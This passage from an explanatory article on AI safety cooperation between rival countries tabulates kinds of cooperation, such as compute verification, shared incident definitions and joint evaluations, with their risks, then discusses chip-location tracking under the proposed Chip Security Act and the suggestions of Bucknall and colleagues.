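| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Hidden flaws that let a country fake compliance | Easier |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries bending standards to suit themselves | Easier |
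| Infrastructure | Shared software or computers for safety research | A rival using them to build stronger models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for help with biological weapons | Revealing secrets about weapons or weak points | Harder |

These are the researchers' own judgements. According to Carnegie's page for the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, Carnegie takes no institutional positions, and RAND's more cautious commentary shows that experts there don't all agree on which kinds of cooperation are too risky. The researchers also assessed how risky each kind of cooperation is, but not how much safer it would make anyone.

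Verification connects this work to the bills in Congress. A device that shows whether a chip has reached a forbidden country could also help two governments check chip locations under a treaty. If the Chip Security Act passes, American companies will have to build some version of it, and safety advocates may gain a tool they could not have got by asking for a treaty. But China is unlikely to trust a tracker that Americans designed to catch Chinese smugglers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals develop such tools together, publish the designs and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws.
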